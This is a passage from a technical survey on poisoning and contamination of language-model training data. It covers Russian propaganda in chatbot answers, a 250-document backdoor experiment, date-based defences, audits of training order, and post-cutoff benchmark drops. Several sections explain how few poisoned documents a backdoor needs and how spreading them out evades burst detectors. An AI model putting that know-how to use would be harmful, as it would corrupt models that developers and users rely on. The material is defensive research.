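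Both results can be right because they cover different kinds of questions. If one question in a hundred falls into a data void and the model repeats propaganda in 70% of those cases, this adds only 0.7 percentage points to the overall rate. Greene and Shapiro's figure better reflects what most users see, while GDI's is more relevant to someone checking an obscure rumour.

Most Russian influence on AI answers may also come from sources outside the Pravda network. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers from AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. These sources appeared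 most often on well-documented topics, a pattern that data voids cannot explain. An ISD test described in The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* found references to Russian state-controlled outlets in nearly one in five answers about the war.

The Latvian study also found that the share of hostile sources did not rise before the election, and the researchers infer from this that the assistants' choice of sources matters more than coordinated interference. The lack of a rise counts against a last-minute campaign, but it is little evidence for or against the influence of a network that has published at a high rate for years, because that influence would already have been present.

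Citations do not show whether the network has affected training, because a model does not cite what it learned during training. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies showing that government control of the media already influences models' output through their training data. The Pravda sites copy Russian state media, so they may add to that influence, but it would be hard to separate the effect of the copies from that of the originals.

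Dates could help tell the routes apart. If a model whose training data ends in 2025 repeats the story from February 2026, the story must have come from a search or from the user's question. If the model repeats a story from 2024 with search turned off, it probably learned the story in training. For now, search is the best explanation for the answers that cite the network, and there is no good evidence that the network itself has changed what a major chatbot learned.

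### Why 250 documents leave no burst

The Pravda network is conspicuous because it publishes so much, but poisoning may not require many documents. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest poisoning experiment to date (Souly, Rando et al., *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Into the training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase.

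The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. Publishing that many would probably leave some trace. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

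An attacker could publish 250 documents in a month at about eight a day. On a site with 100 new pages a day, the cumulative-sum alarm with an allowance of 10 would not go off, and if the documents were spread over 250 sites, each site would have only one extra page. The Pravda network publishes 250 articles in about a quarter of an hour. An attacker would also gain nothing from publishing in a burst. Souly and colleagues scattered the documents at random through the training data, and in a related experiment, packing many poisoned examples close together made them less effective.

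Low numbers of poisoned documents also make every other kind of detector less useful. The largest model's training data would fill about 155 million documents of that length, so roughly one in 620,000 was poisoned. A filter that caught all 250 and wrongly flagged one clean document in 100,000 would still raise about 1,550 false alarms, and only 14% of its flags would be correct. A developer might accept deleting all 1,800 flagged documents, since losing so few clean ones does almost no harm, but few filters are that accurate.

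The experiment leaves out several obstacles a real attack would face. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether a crawler would have collected them or a quality filter would have removed them. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They tested only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters.

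The finding that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor does not show that 15 million Pravda articles had an enormous effect. Souly and colleagues did not try to make a model state a false claim as fact, and that could take a very different number of documents. A backdoor can rely on a phrase that hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so nothing else in the training data counteracts it, whereas other text about Ukraine can contradict a false claim about Ukraine.

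### How far to trust the date on a page

The publisher chooses the date printed on a page and can backdate a new page by years. Other dates come from parties with less reason to lie, but each establishes a narrower fact.

| Date | Who sets it | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed on the page | The publisher | When the publisher says the page appeared | Backdating takes seconds |
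| Latest purchase of the domain | The domain registry | When the present owner may have taken over | A lapse and renewal can look like a sale |
| First capture in a web archive | The archive | The page existed by then | The page may be much older, or its text may have changed since |
| Collection by a crawler | The crawler's operator | What the page contained at that moment | It does not show when the text first appeared |
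| Wikipedia edit | Wikipedia | When an account made a particular change | It does not show why |

An archive's first capture of a page can reveal a problem with a later printed date, but it can't prove that an earlier one is false. If an archive captured a page in March 2023 and the page is now dated June 2024, the printed date is wrong or somebody has changed the page. If the page is dated June 2019 and the first capture is from March 2023, the page may be backdated, or the archive may have been slow to find it. The study of C4 found that slow or missing captures are common.

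Many pages together can provide better evidence than a single page. It would be odd if a thousand articles had dates spread over 2019 but a web archive first captured them all in one week of March 2023. But the archive may have discovered the whole site that week, or the site may have moved to new addresses. The text is sometimes more decisive, because an article dated 2019 that mentions the COVID-19 pandemic cannot be entirely from 2019.

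Old pages with new text are a harder problem. An archive's first capture shows that an address was in use, but checking whether the current text is equally old requires comparing it with the captured version. If a paragraph is missing from the March capture and present in the June one, someone added it in between. Repeated crawls can narrow down the date of a change in the same way, but monthly crawls cannot show whether 250 pages changed in the same hour or on 30 different days, so a real burst of edits would not be visible in the record.

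The Pravda data include both independently observed dates and dates supplied by the network itself. CheckFirst built its collection from the sites' own systems and updated it every hour, so it can check the printed dates of articles that appeared after collection began to within about an hour. For older articles, including those DFRLab used to date the launch of each site, the evidence is mostly the dates the network's operators supplied. Defences that train a model on dated slices of its data face the same problem with every page whose appearance nobody recorded at the time.

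## Defences that use the dates and order of training examples

A developer with trustworthy dates can limit the harm from poisoned data without finding any of it. Wang and Feizi (2023) proposed a way to do this in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*. Earlier threat models measured an attack by the number of poisoned examples, which is a fragile basis for a defence when publishing costs almost nothing, since someone who can post 100 pages in an afternoon can often post 10,000. Timing is a firmer basis, because an attacker who starts today cannot have started last year, however much they spend.

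### Earliness and duration

Wang and Feizi give every training example a birth date, the time at which it first became available for collection. They then measure an attack in two ways. Earliness is how long ago it started, and duration is how long it lasted. Let T be the latest period in the training data, such as a month, and let P be the set of birth dates of the poisoned examples. Counting in whole periods,

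earliness = T − min(P) + 1

duration = max(P) − min(P) + 1

If the data run to December (month 12) and an attacker poisoned some of them in March and May, the earliness is 12 − 3 + 1 = 10 months and the duration is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 months. April counts towards the duration even though no data were poisoned that month. Neither measure depends on the number of poisoned examples.

The method assumes that attackers can choose what to publish and when, but cannot set birth dates directly, such as by giving a June example a January date. If they could, they could add examples to every month in the record in one afternoon. A collector's own record of when it first obtained the exact text meets this condition, provided nobody can alter the record later. A date that the publisher prints on a web page does not.

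### One model for each stretch of time

Temporal aggregation is a defence that trains a separate model on each run of n consecutive periods. The k most recent models then vote on each answer. Poisoned data can influence only the models whose training periods include it.

Suppose that n is 1 and k is 5, so five models, each trained on one month of data from August to December, vote on the topic of a news headline. All five choose "politics". An attack that began in November could have affected only the November and December models. Even if both switched to "sport", "politics" would still win by three votes to two. An attack that began in October could have affected three models, which might be enough to change the answer.

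The first theorem generalises this example. If an attack has an earliness of at most e, it can have reached only the newest e models. Let A(y) be the number of votes for answer y among the other k − e. Leaving ties aside, the attack cannot change the winning answer y if

A(y) − A(y′) > e for every other answer y′.

Among the models the attacker cannot affect, the winner must lead every rival by more votes than there are models the attacker can affect. The winner then stays ahead even in the worst case, when all the models the attacker can affect vote for the strongest rival.

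When the vote is split, the guarantee can depend on which model is in the minority. Suppose that four of the five models predict politics and one predicts sport, and that the attack has an earliness of 2. If the December model predicts sport, the three older models all predict politics, and a lead of 3 is enough for a guarantee. If the August model predicts sport, politics leads by only 2 to 1 among the older models, so there is no guarantee.

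The second theorem concerns an attack's duration. Each period's data go into n overlapping models, so an attack that lasts d periods can reach up to w = d + n − 1 consecutive models. Nobody knows when the attack happened, so for every run of w consecutive models among the k, the winner must lead each rival by more than w votes among the other models.

With n = 2 and k = 5, the models overlap like this:

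| Model trained on | Reached by an attack in October | Reached by an attack in September and October |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | no | no |
| August and September | no | yes |
| September and October | yes | yes |
| October and November | yes | yes |
| November and December | no | no |

A unanimous vote survives the one-month attack, which reaches two models. The two-month attack reaches three, so the theorem does not guarantee the answer. If n were 1, the two-month attack would reach only two models and the theorem would guarantee it. Longer runs give each model more data, but they also let each poisoned month reach more models.

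The earliness guarantee suits a company that usually discovers and removes poisoned data within two months, because any attack it has not yet discovered is probably recent. The duration guarantee is more useful against a short campaign that nobody noticed at the time. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who has added a little poisoned data every month for years, and a cumulative-sum alarm can miss this kind of campaign too.

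### What the protection costs

Temporal aggregation does not detect bad data. In the first example, the company would keep giving the right answer without learning that its November and December data were bad. The models' disagreement might be a clue, but natural drift also causes disagreement. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, a model trained on the latest month's headlines would have known words that the older models had never seen in that context. The older models could have outvoted it when it was right, because the vote resists sudden change, whatever the cause.

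Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, covering 71 months. Their benchmark simulates a developer who collects data continuously and regularly deploys an updated model. The tests confirmed that the defence can provide guarantees on real data that change over time, but doing so lowers accuracy.

The benchmark averages about 2,700 headlines a month, which helps explain that drawback. With n = 1, each model learns from only one month of headlines, while an undefended model could learn from everything collected so far. A larger n gives each model more data but weakens the duration guarantee. A larger k protects against attacks that began longer ago but brings in older models. Even a unanimous vote needs at least 25 models to withstand an attack that began up to 12 months ago, and the oldest of them would be about two years out of date.

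### Voting with language models

Nobody appears to have extended temporal aggregation itself to large language models. Training several models from scratch on separate slices of data would leave each with much less text, and every answer would require running all of them. A language model also generates its answer one token at a time, so changing one token can change everything that follows.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, address the last of these problems with a related method that limits the number of changed examples rather than their dates. They split a fine-tuning dataset (data for further training that adapts an existing model to a task) into separate parts, train a copy of the model on each, and have the copies vote on the text. Changing one example affects only one copy. If 20 copies agree on a token, an attacker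 who changes nine examples can change at most nine votes, so the token still wins by at least 11 to 9.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 copies of a small language model, each on 100 examples, to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to make the system choose a different valid tool. But the system took 150 seconds to answer on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay, but not the extra computation.

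The guarantees were weaker for preference data. With 20 copies and basic voting, only 10 to 46% of prompts, depending on the model, were guaranteed to keep the same first answer token when nine examples were changed. A vote with a run-off raised this to 42 to 62%. Real attacks did much less damage than the worst case. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the vote.

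If developers split the data by date instead, the same kind of vote could limit an attack's duration. This seems more practical for fine-tuning than for initial training, because the datasets are smaller and the copies start from a model that can already write. It would not protect against poison in the original model, which all the copies share.

Another difficulty is that an attacker can adjust to how a model responds. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, point out that Wang and Feizi's attacker poisons the data in one go and does not adapt. Adaptation matters less for temporal aggregation than it might seem, because the theorems already assume that every model the attacker can affect votes in the worst possible way. It would matter if the poisoned system's answers changed what honest people wrote afterwards, because the theorems treat the rest of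 the data as fixed.

Bose and colleagues assume instead that each new example has a fixed chance of being poisoned, and calculate a ceiling on the average damage that an adaptive attacker can do in the long run. They tested the ceiling on simple classifiers, including one that scores chatbot answers for helpfulness, and the damage from every attack they tried stayed below it. They leave deep neural networks trained on human feedback to future work.

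Temporal aggregation might still help against the 250-document attack that Souly and colleagues tested. If an attacker published all 250 documents within one month, only one monthly model would be trained on them. Spreading them evenly over 25 months would defeat the guarantee, because every model would be trained on ten of them. But ten might well be too few to plant the backdoor, since 100 were too few in the experiment. Nobody has tested this on models trained on separate months of text.

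### Checking what a developer trained on

Temporal aggregation protects a developer from outsiders. A regulator or customer may instead worry that the developer is lying about the training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a test based on the order in which a model saw its examples. This order is usually unrelated to calendar dates because developers shuffle their data before training.

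The developer gives an auditor the training data in order, the code, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The auditor then checks whether each checkpoint remembers the data that supposedly came just before it. Choi and colleagues measure this with the model's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts a text better. The memorisation of an example d at checkpoint W is

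M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d,

where the held-out text comes from the same source but plays no part in training. The jump in memorisation from one checkpoint to the next is

Δ = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

For example, suppose the loss on one article falls from 3.02 to 2.85 between two checkpoints, while the average loss on held-out text falls from 3.00 to 2.95. Memorisation rises from −0.02 to 0.10, so Δ is 0.12. Comparing against the held-out loss removes the improvement that the model would have made without seeing this article.

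To test the claimed order, the auditor finds the median Δ for all the training data, then samples examples that supposedly came just before the checkpoint. If the order is false, each sampled example has an even chance of being above the median, and the probability that at least 70 out of 100 would be above it is about 1 in 25,000.

A dishonest developer might still look for a false dataset and order that lead to the same final model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the developer to calculate a hash of the dataset, a checksum that changes completely after any edit. The hash, combined with a number the developer picks, determines the model's random starting point and the order of the data. Swapping one document afterwards would produce a different order, which the checkpoints would not match.

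### What the order test catches and misses

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorisation of each stretch of data was highest at the first checkpoint after it trained on that data. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of models whose makers published the exact training order. The pattern faded towards the end of training in the 70-million-parameter version but stayed clear in the one-billion-parameter version.

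The researchers then simulated several kinds of cheating. In one, the developer invents intermediate checkpoints by averaging two real ones. The false checkpoints lacked the expected memory of recent data, and a sample of 1% of the data was enough to reveal this. In another, the developer joins two separate training runs and hides the data used early in the second. The model's parameters jumped at the join, and its memory of earlier data stopped there.

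A developer might also claim to have used data that it skipped, perhaps to save money or avoid required safety training. Skipped examples should look like held-out text. The auditor finds the 10% of held-out examples with the lowest Δ and counts how many of the claimed training examples fall in the same range. If 6% do, the developer may have skipped up to 6/10, or 60%, of that stretch. Because this is only an upper limit, the auditor has to repeat part of the training to confirm that data was skipped. The limit was tight enough to reveal even 5% of missing data in GPT-2, but not in the smallest Pythia model.

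With a 1% sample, these checks use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Repeating suspicious stretches takes more compute, and the auditor needs suitable hardware.

Hidden additions are much harder to catch, because the auditor cannot test a model's memory of undisclosed documents. When the researchers added 50% more text to one stretch of GPT-2's training, or 5% more from a different source, the memory test showed no difference. However, the additions caused an unusually large change in the model's parameters, and repeating that stretch of training revealed the discrepancy. A developer could hide the unusual change by leaving out an equal amount of declared data, but the auditor might then detect the omission.

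Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss small additions to the training data, so it cannot yet find inserted backdoors. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment were a far smaller share of the data than the additions in these tests. The method also misses small direct edits to a model's parameters, and it does not cover reinforcement learning, including RLHF, where the data are not known in advance.

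Even a perfect version of this defence would check only whether the developer was honest about its training data. A company that unknowingly collected 250 poisoned pages and disclosed its whole dataset would pass, although the auditor would at least have the right data to search.

### Traces of order in finished models

Later research found that a finished model also retains traces of its training order, so some checks do not need checkpoints. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared how well a model predicts its training examples with when those examples appeared in training. Models tend to predict later examples slightly better. The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over many examples.

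The purpose is to find out whether someone built their model from another developer's. If that developer shuffled its training data at random, an unrelated model's behaviour would correlate with the order only by chance, so the probability of a false match can be calculated exactly. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia or from OLMo, another family with published training data. For all but six, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was about 1 in 100 million or less. The three weakest results among the Pythia models came from versions that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

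The test also exposed an apparent error in a public record. The documentation for one Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters says that duplicates were removed from its training data. But what the model had memorized matched the order of the version with duplicates, and a match this strong had about a 1 in 10⁶⁰ probability of occurring by chance. There is no sign of bad intent, and a mix-up of files would explain the error. Researchers often use this model to study how training works, so the label could have misled them for years about its training data.

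This test requires the training data in its original order, which most companies keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company could disclose the order of just one part, such as its Wikipedia articles, and let an outsider run the test on that.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found that a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads, can reflect the order of its training data. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on six similar datasets, one after another. The average activations for the six datasets lay along a straight line in the order of training, and a simple classifier could distinguish names learned early from names learned late with about 90% accuracy. A method like this might one day help an auditor find material that someone added late in training. However, the experiment used six separate training stages, and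 a few documents scattered through shuffled data would be much harder to find.

### Signed and logged records

Temporal aggregation needs dates that nobody can change afterwards, and the order test needs a dataset that the developer cannot swap. A signed log can help with both. Suppose a company enters a hash of all the data it collected in March in a public log on 31 March. Each new entry also includes a hash of the previous one. If someone adds a document to the March data in June, the data will no longer match the March entry. Changing that entry would alter every later one, and anyone who had kept a copy of the log would notice.

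The log shows that the March data existed by 31 March, so an attacker who arrived in June could not have added anything to them. Temporal aggregation requires this guarantee. Like any checksum, the log does not show that the data were sound, or that the company recorded everything it collected.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with agencies from the United States, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to keep a signed, append-only ledger of data changes. Whoever revises a dataset, including one used for RLHF, should sign the new version. Organisations should also sign data when they take them in and check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop the training and audit the database. The agencies accept that organisations may sometimes need to delete old data, so a missing document would not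 always be a sign of tampering.

*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends that developers log the hashes of their training datasets before training starts. A developer who logged them only afterwards could remove embarrassing data first. The paper's prototype verifies the finished model's file but does not yet record which data went into the model.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), which is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name, describes a more complete system. The system creates a signed record each time someone processes a dataset or trains a model, and links the records so that an auditor can follow the whole chain. Special hardware isolates the work so that the company renting out the computers cannot secretly alter it. The researchers, from the chip maker Intel, tried a prototype by fine-tuning two fairly small language models. Their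 design assumes that the hardware has no known flaws and that the organisation running the log of records is honest.

Even with signed records, a developer could register a clean dataset and train on another. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes to solve this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The provenance records would establish which datasets the developer was allowed to use, and the proofs would show which batches of data actually changed the model. In 2023, Choi and colleagues had rejected cryptographic proofs of a whole training run because they were impractically slow. Proofs of fine-tuning are more realistic because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation, but they cannot show what the model learned before fine-tuning.

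## Test questions published before and after a model's training cutoff

Checking signed records or training order requires the developer's help, or at least its training data. An outsider usually has only the finished model and a stated training cutoff, but these are enough to check for post-cutoff decay, a drop in accuracy on questions published after the cutoff. The tester sorts a benchmark's questions by publication date and compares the model's accuracy on each side of the cutoff. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the methods that work even when testers can see only a model's answers.

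Small samples can mislead. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 older questions right and 50 of 100 newer ones. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is 7 points, so a 10-point drop could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions in each group, the standard error is only 2.2 points, and chance would almost never produce a 10-point drop. Even then, the tester knows only that accuracy changed with the date.

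### From Codeforces to LiveCodeBench

Programmers noticed such drops soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) cites an informal test from that month on Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten of the easiest older problems and none of ten recent ones.

Roberts and colleagues then ran a much larger test with about 8,100 Codeforces problems and about 840 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing code. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both had a training cutoff of September 2021. For each problem, they counted mentions of its name or number in public GitHub repositories, as a rough measure of how many copies a crawler could have found.

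Among older Codeforces problems of equal difficulty, GPT-4's odds of passing a test case rose by 4.5% with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the problem's GitHub count. Among newer problems, the count made no difference. This is better evidence of contamination than a drop in performance alone, because harder recent problems would not explain why extra copies stopped helping. Nor does the smaller number of newer problems explain it, since the margins of error of the two estimates do not overlap. Project Euler is less informative because neither model solved any of its 73 newest puzzles, so there were no successes to compare with the GitHub count.

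In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) applied the test to whole datasets. They checked whether 12 models could beat the trivial rule of always giving the most common answer on 16 classification tasks. Models did so more often on datasets released before their training data was collected. To check whether newer tasks were simply harder, they looked at the accuracy of smaller models trained specifically for each task and found no relation to release year.

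They describe the date comparison as having high recall but low precision, meaning it usually catches contamination that raises scores but also picks up other changes. They added three methods with the opposite strengths: searching the training data where they could, prompting models to reproduce examples, and looking for answers that matched a dataset word for word. On a task that turns questions into database queries, models with more matches had higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.88. This suggests contamination, but a model that is simply better at writing queries will also match the reference answers more often.

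*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) made the date comparison routine by recording the release date of each of its 511 contest problems, which were published between May 2023 and May 2024. Testers can then score a model only on problems newer than its cutoff. One DeepSeek model, released in September 2023, solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions, and almost none of the September ones. GPT-4o's scores fell on problems published from November, its stated cutoff, onward.

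The other models' scores help to rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that September's problems were much harder than May's. GPT-4-Turbo had a cutoff of April 2023, so every problem in the collection should have been new to it, and its scores didn't fall sharply in any month. The Claude 3 models had a cutoff of August 2023, in the middle of the period, and their scores didn't fall sharply either, so passing a cutoff does not by itself cause a drop.

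The drops were also mostly confined to LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, stayed fairly stable. This would make sense if the models' training data contained many LeetCode solutions and few from AtCoder. A general loss of ability on recent problems should have lowered scores on both sites.

### Generated questions that showed no drop

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) showed that post-cutoff decay depends heavily on how people write the questions, which makes it a less dependable sign of contamination than these results suggested. The paper set out to explain why models' scores on RealMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, had not fallen after their cutoffs. RealMath takes its questions from papers on arXiv, a public archive that developers often use for training, so models should have seen many of the older papers.

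Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They collected 20,277 arXiv papers in mathematics and physics from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from the papers into questions that take several steps to solve and have a single definite answer. A second model filtered out trivial and duplicate questions, and people checked the rest. This left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months. Eight models answered them, two each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta. Their training cutoffs fell between October 2023 and January 2025.

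Models were on average 2.19 percentage points more accurate on questions published after their training cutoff than on those published before it (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). In physics, all eight models scored higher on the later questions, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. In mathematics, six scored higher, while Llama 3.3 scored 5.2 points lower and o3-mini 3.5 points lower. The average gain was about 3.6 points in physics and 0.8 in mathematics, so most of the overall gain came from physics.

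The confidence interval is probably too narrow. It treats the 16 results, one per model and subject, as independent, but every model answered the same questions, so a few months of easy questions near the end of the period would have raised all their scores together. Zhang and colleagues call the rise a puzzle and speculate that arXiv's rapid growth may have brought in more trivial papers, which would make for easier questions. The evidence that scores did not fall is much stronger than the evidence that passing a cutoff improves them.

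To test whether the question format was responsible, the researchers removed five meaningful terms from the abstracts of 400 of the papers and had three of the eight models fill in the blanks. The table gives each model's change in accuracy after its cutoff, in percentage points.

| Model | Generated questions, physics | Generated questions, mathematics | Fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +3.7 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
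| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.1 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.5 | +4.1 | −1.5 |

The direction reversed for all three models, but the falls are small. If the 2,000 blanks were split evenly around the cutoff, the standard error of each difference would be about 2.2 points, so none of the falls is convincing on its own. The falls were larger on a second set of blanks, made from the abstracts of RealMath's papers and given to three older models. GPT-4o-mini fell by 3.8 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B by 5.25. Because the second set used different models and papers, the table gives the fairest comparison with the generated questions.

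Memorisation is a natural explanation for the contrast. A model that has read an abstract may remember the missing word, while a question that requires five steps of reasoning from a theorem shares little wording with the paper. But filling in blanks also tests vocabulary. An abstract from 2025 may use a term that was barely in use in 2023, and a model could miss it even if it hadn't memorised any older abstracts.

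### What happened when the problems were reworded

The experiment on LiveCodeBench avoids the vocabulary problem. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the names, the story and the test case values but keeping the algorithm that solves each one. One original problem is to find two numbers in an array that add up to a target, and in the new version the numbers are weights in a list. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop in performance after their cutoffs.

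The paper presents this as a warning that the signal is fragile, since a light rewrite can remove it. The result also strengthens the case that the original drop came from memory. If the later problems had simply required harder algorithms, the rewritten versions would have too, and the drop would have remained, unless the rewriting had made the older problems harder or the newer ones easier for some unrelated reason.

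Rewording had a weaker effect on multiple-choice questions about dated events listed on Wikipedia. GPT-3.5-Turbo's drop shrank from 2.65 points to 0.62, and GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.04 to a rise of 2.81. But GPT-4o-mini still fell by 4.99 points, compared with 7.59 on the original questions. Some drop should remain here, because rewording a question doesn't give a model the missing information about an event that happened after its training ended.

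### Tracing answers to their source papers

Zhang and colleagues also looked for traces of the source papers inside a model. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers used OLMo 2, a seven-billion-parameter model whose training data is public. They chose 40 arXiv papers from that data and produced one fill-in-the-blank question and one generated question about each.

They then estimated how much each training document had influenced the model's answer. Retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too much computing, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

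influence of document z ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here f is the log-probability the model gives to the answer, and L(z) is its loss on the document. ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would increase a quantity fastest. G describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Broadly, a document gets a high score if learning more from it would also make the answer more likely.

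The researchers ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, for each question.

| Position of the source paper | Fill-in-the-blank | Generated question |
|---|---|---|
| First | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| In the top three | 40 of 40 (100%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

A random ranking would put the right paper first about once in 10,000 attempts, so even 7 out of 40 is far above chance. The difference between the formats is still large, which supports the idea that generated questions depend less on a model's memory of the paper.

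However, a fill-in-the-blank question contains most of the abstract, and the shared wording could raise the paper's score even if the model does not need the paper to answer. The experiment also did not measure OLMo 2's accuracy on questions from before and after its cutoff. It makes the proposed explanation for the missing drop more plausible but does not test it directly.

### Contamination without a drop

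OLMo 2 had trained on all 40 papers, so a steady score on generated questions about them would not show that the papers were absent from its training data. Zhang and colleagues say they do not take the lack of a drop to mean there was no contamination.

Part of the difficulty is defining contamination. The model was trained on the theorem but not on the question that o4-mini later generated about it. The score is still a fair measure of the model's reasoning if training on the theorem gave it no advantage, but not if the question was a close variant of an example in the paper. The date test can detect only an advantage that differs between old and new questions, so it cannot determine whether the model was trained on the material.

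The comparison can also fail to show a real advantage from leaked answers. If a leak adds five points to a model's score on the old questions, but the new questions happen to be five points easier, the two scores will match. A model that would have solved 98% of the old questions anyway can gain at most two points from a leak. If the new questions have leaked as well, both scores will be too high, with no drop between them.

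Li and Flanigan found a possible case of that last problem. GPT-3 models did surprisingly well on a dataset of statements by the US central bank, even though the dataset was released after the models' cutoffs. Its creators had tested OpenAI's models on it while preparing their paper, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those queries in later updates. A developer may therefore see a question before its publication date.

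*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends that testers who find no contamination say which method they used and what access they had, instead of presenting the result as evidence of clean training data.

### Harder questions, new facts and vague cutoffs

A drop in scores after the cutoff is also ambiguous, because the newer questions may be harder in ways that can be hard to see. On Codeforces, Roberts and colleagues found that the typical public test input was 18 characters long before the cutoff and 38 after it. Longer inputs may be harder to handle, so the older and newer problems were not quite the same kind of task, even when their official difficulty ratings matched.

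Sometimes the two groups differ in too many other ways for a comparison to be useful. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's forecasts had a success rate of 74.4% for periods before its cutoff and 72.8% for periods after it, with a 95% interval for the difference from −5.3 to +8.5 points. The paper does not treat this as a measure of contamination, because the periods also differed in the number of papers available and possibly in how hard the topics were to predict. That seems right, and a significant difference would have had the same problem.

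Accuracy can also drop after the cutoff because the questions depend on new facts. If a model can name the winner of a 2023 election but not a 2026 one, that is not evidence of cheating. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) uses such drops to find where a model's training data end. It tests models on 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looks for dates at which answer quality changes abruptly. A drop that suggests contamination on a programming benchmark is expected on a news quiz. Many benchmarks fall between the two, such as those with programming questions that require a recently released software library.

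Pęzik and colleagues also found that cutoffs are often vague. The score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped in September 2023, although OpenAI gives a cutoff in mid-2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of a maximum of 2, dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The researchers suggest that its developer may have trained it mainly on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of newer material. A model's own answer about its cutoff can also be wrong. When asked, Grok 4 gave a date a year earlier than both its developer's date and the measured one.

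Some of the drop may come from refusals rather than missing knowledge. Developers train many chatbots to decline questions about recent events, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions after its second drop. Refusals count as wrong answers, even if the model's training data contained the right ones.

An incorrect cutoff can hide contamination. Suppose a model scores 60% on questions it has seen, published before its true cutoff, and 40% on questions published after it. If the stated cutoff is six months too late and the tester uses the 12 months before it, half of the questions counted as old will be new to the model. The average score on the old set will be 50%, and the 20-point drop will look like 10. Old web pages that remain in new crawls blur the boundary further, as *Dated Data* showed for Wikipedia.

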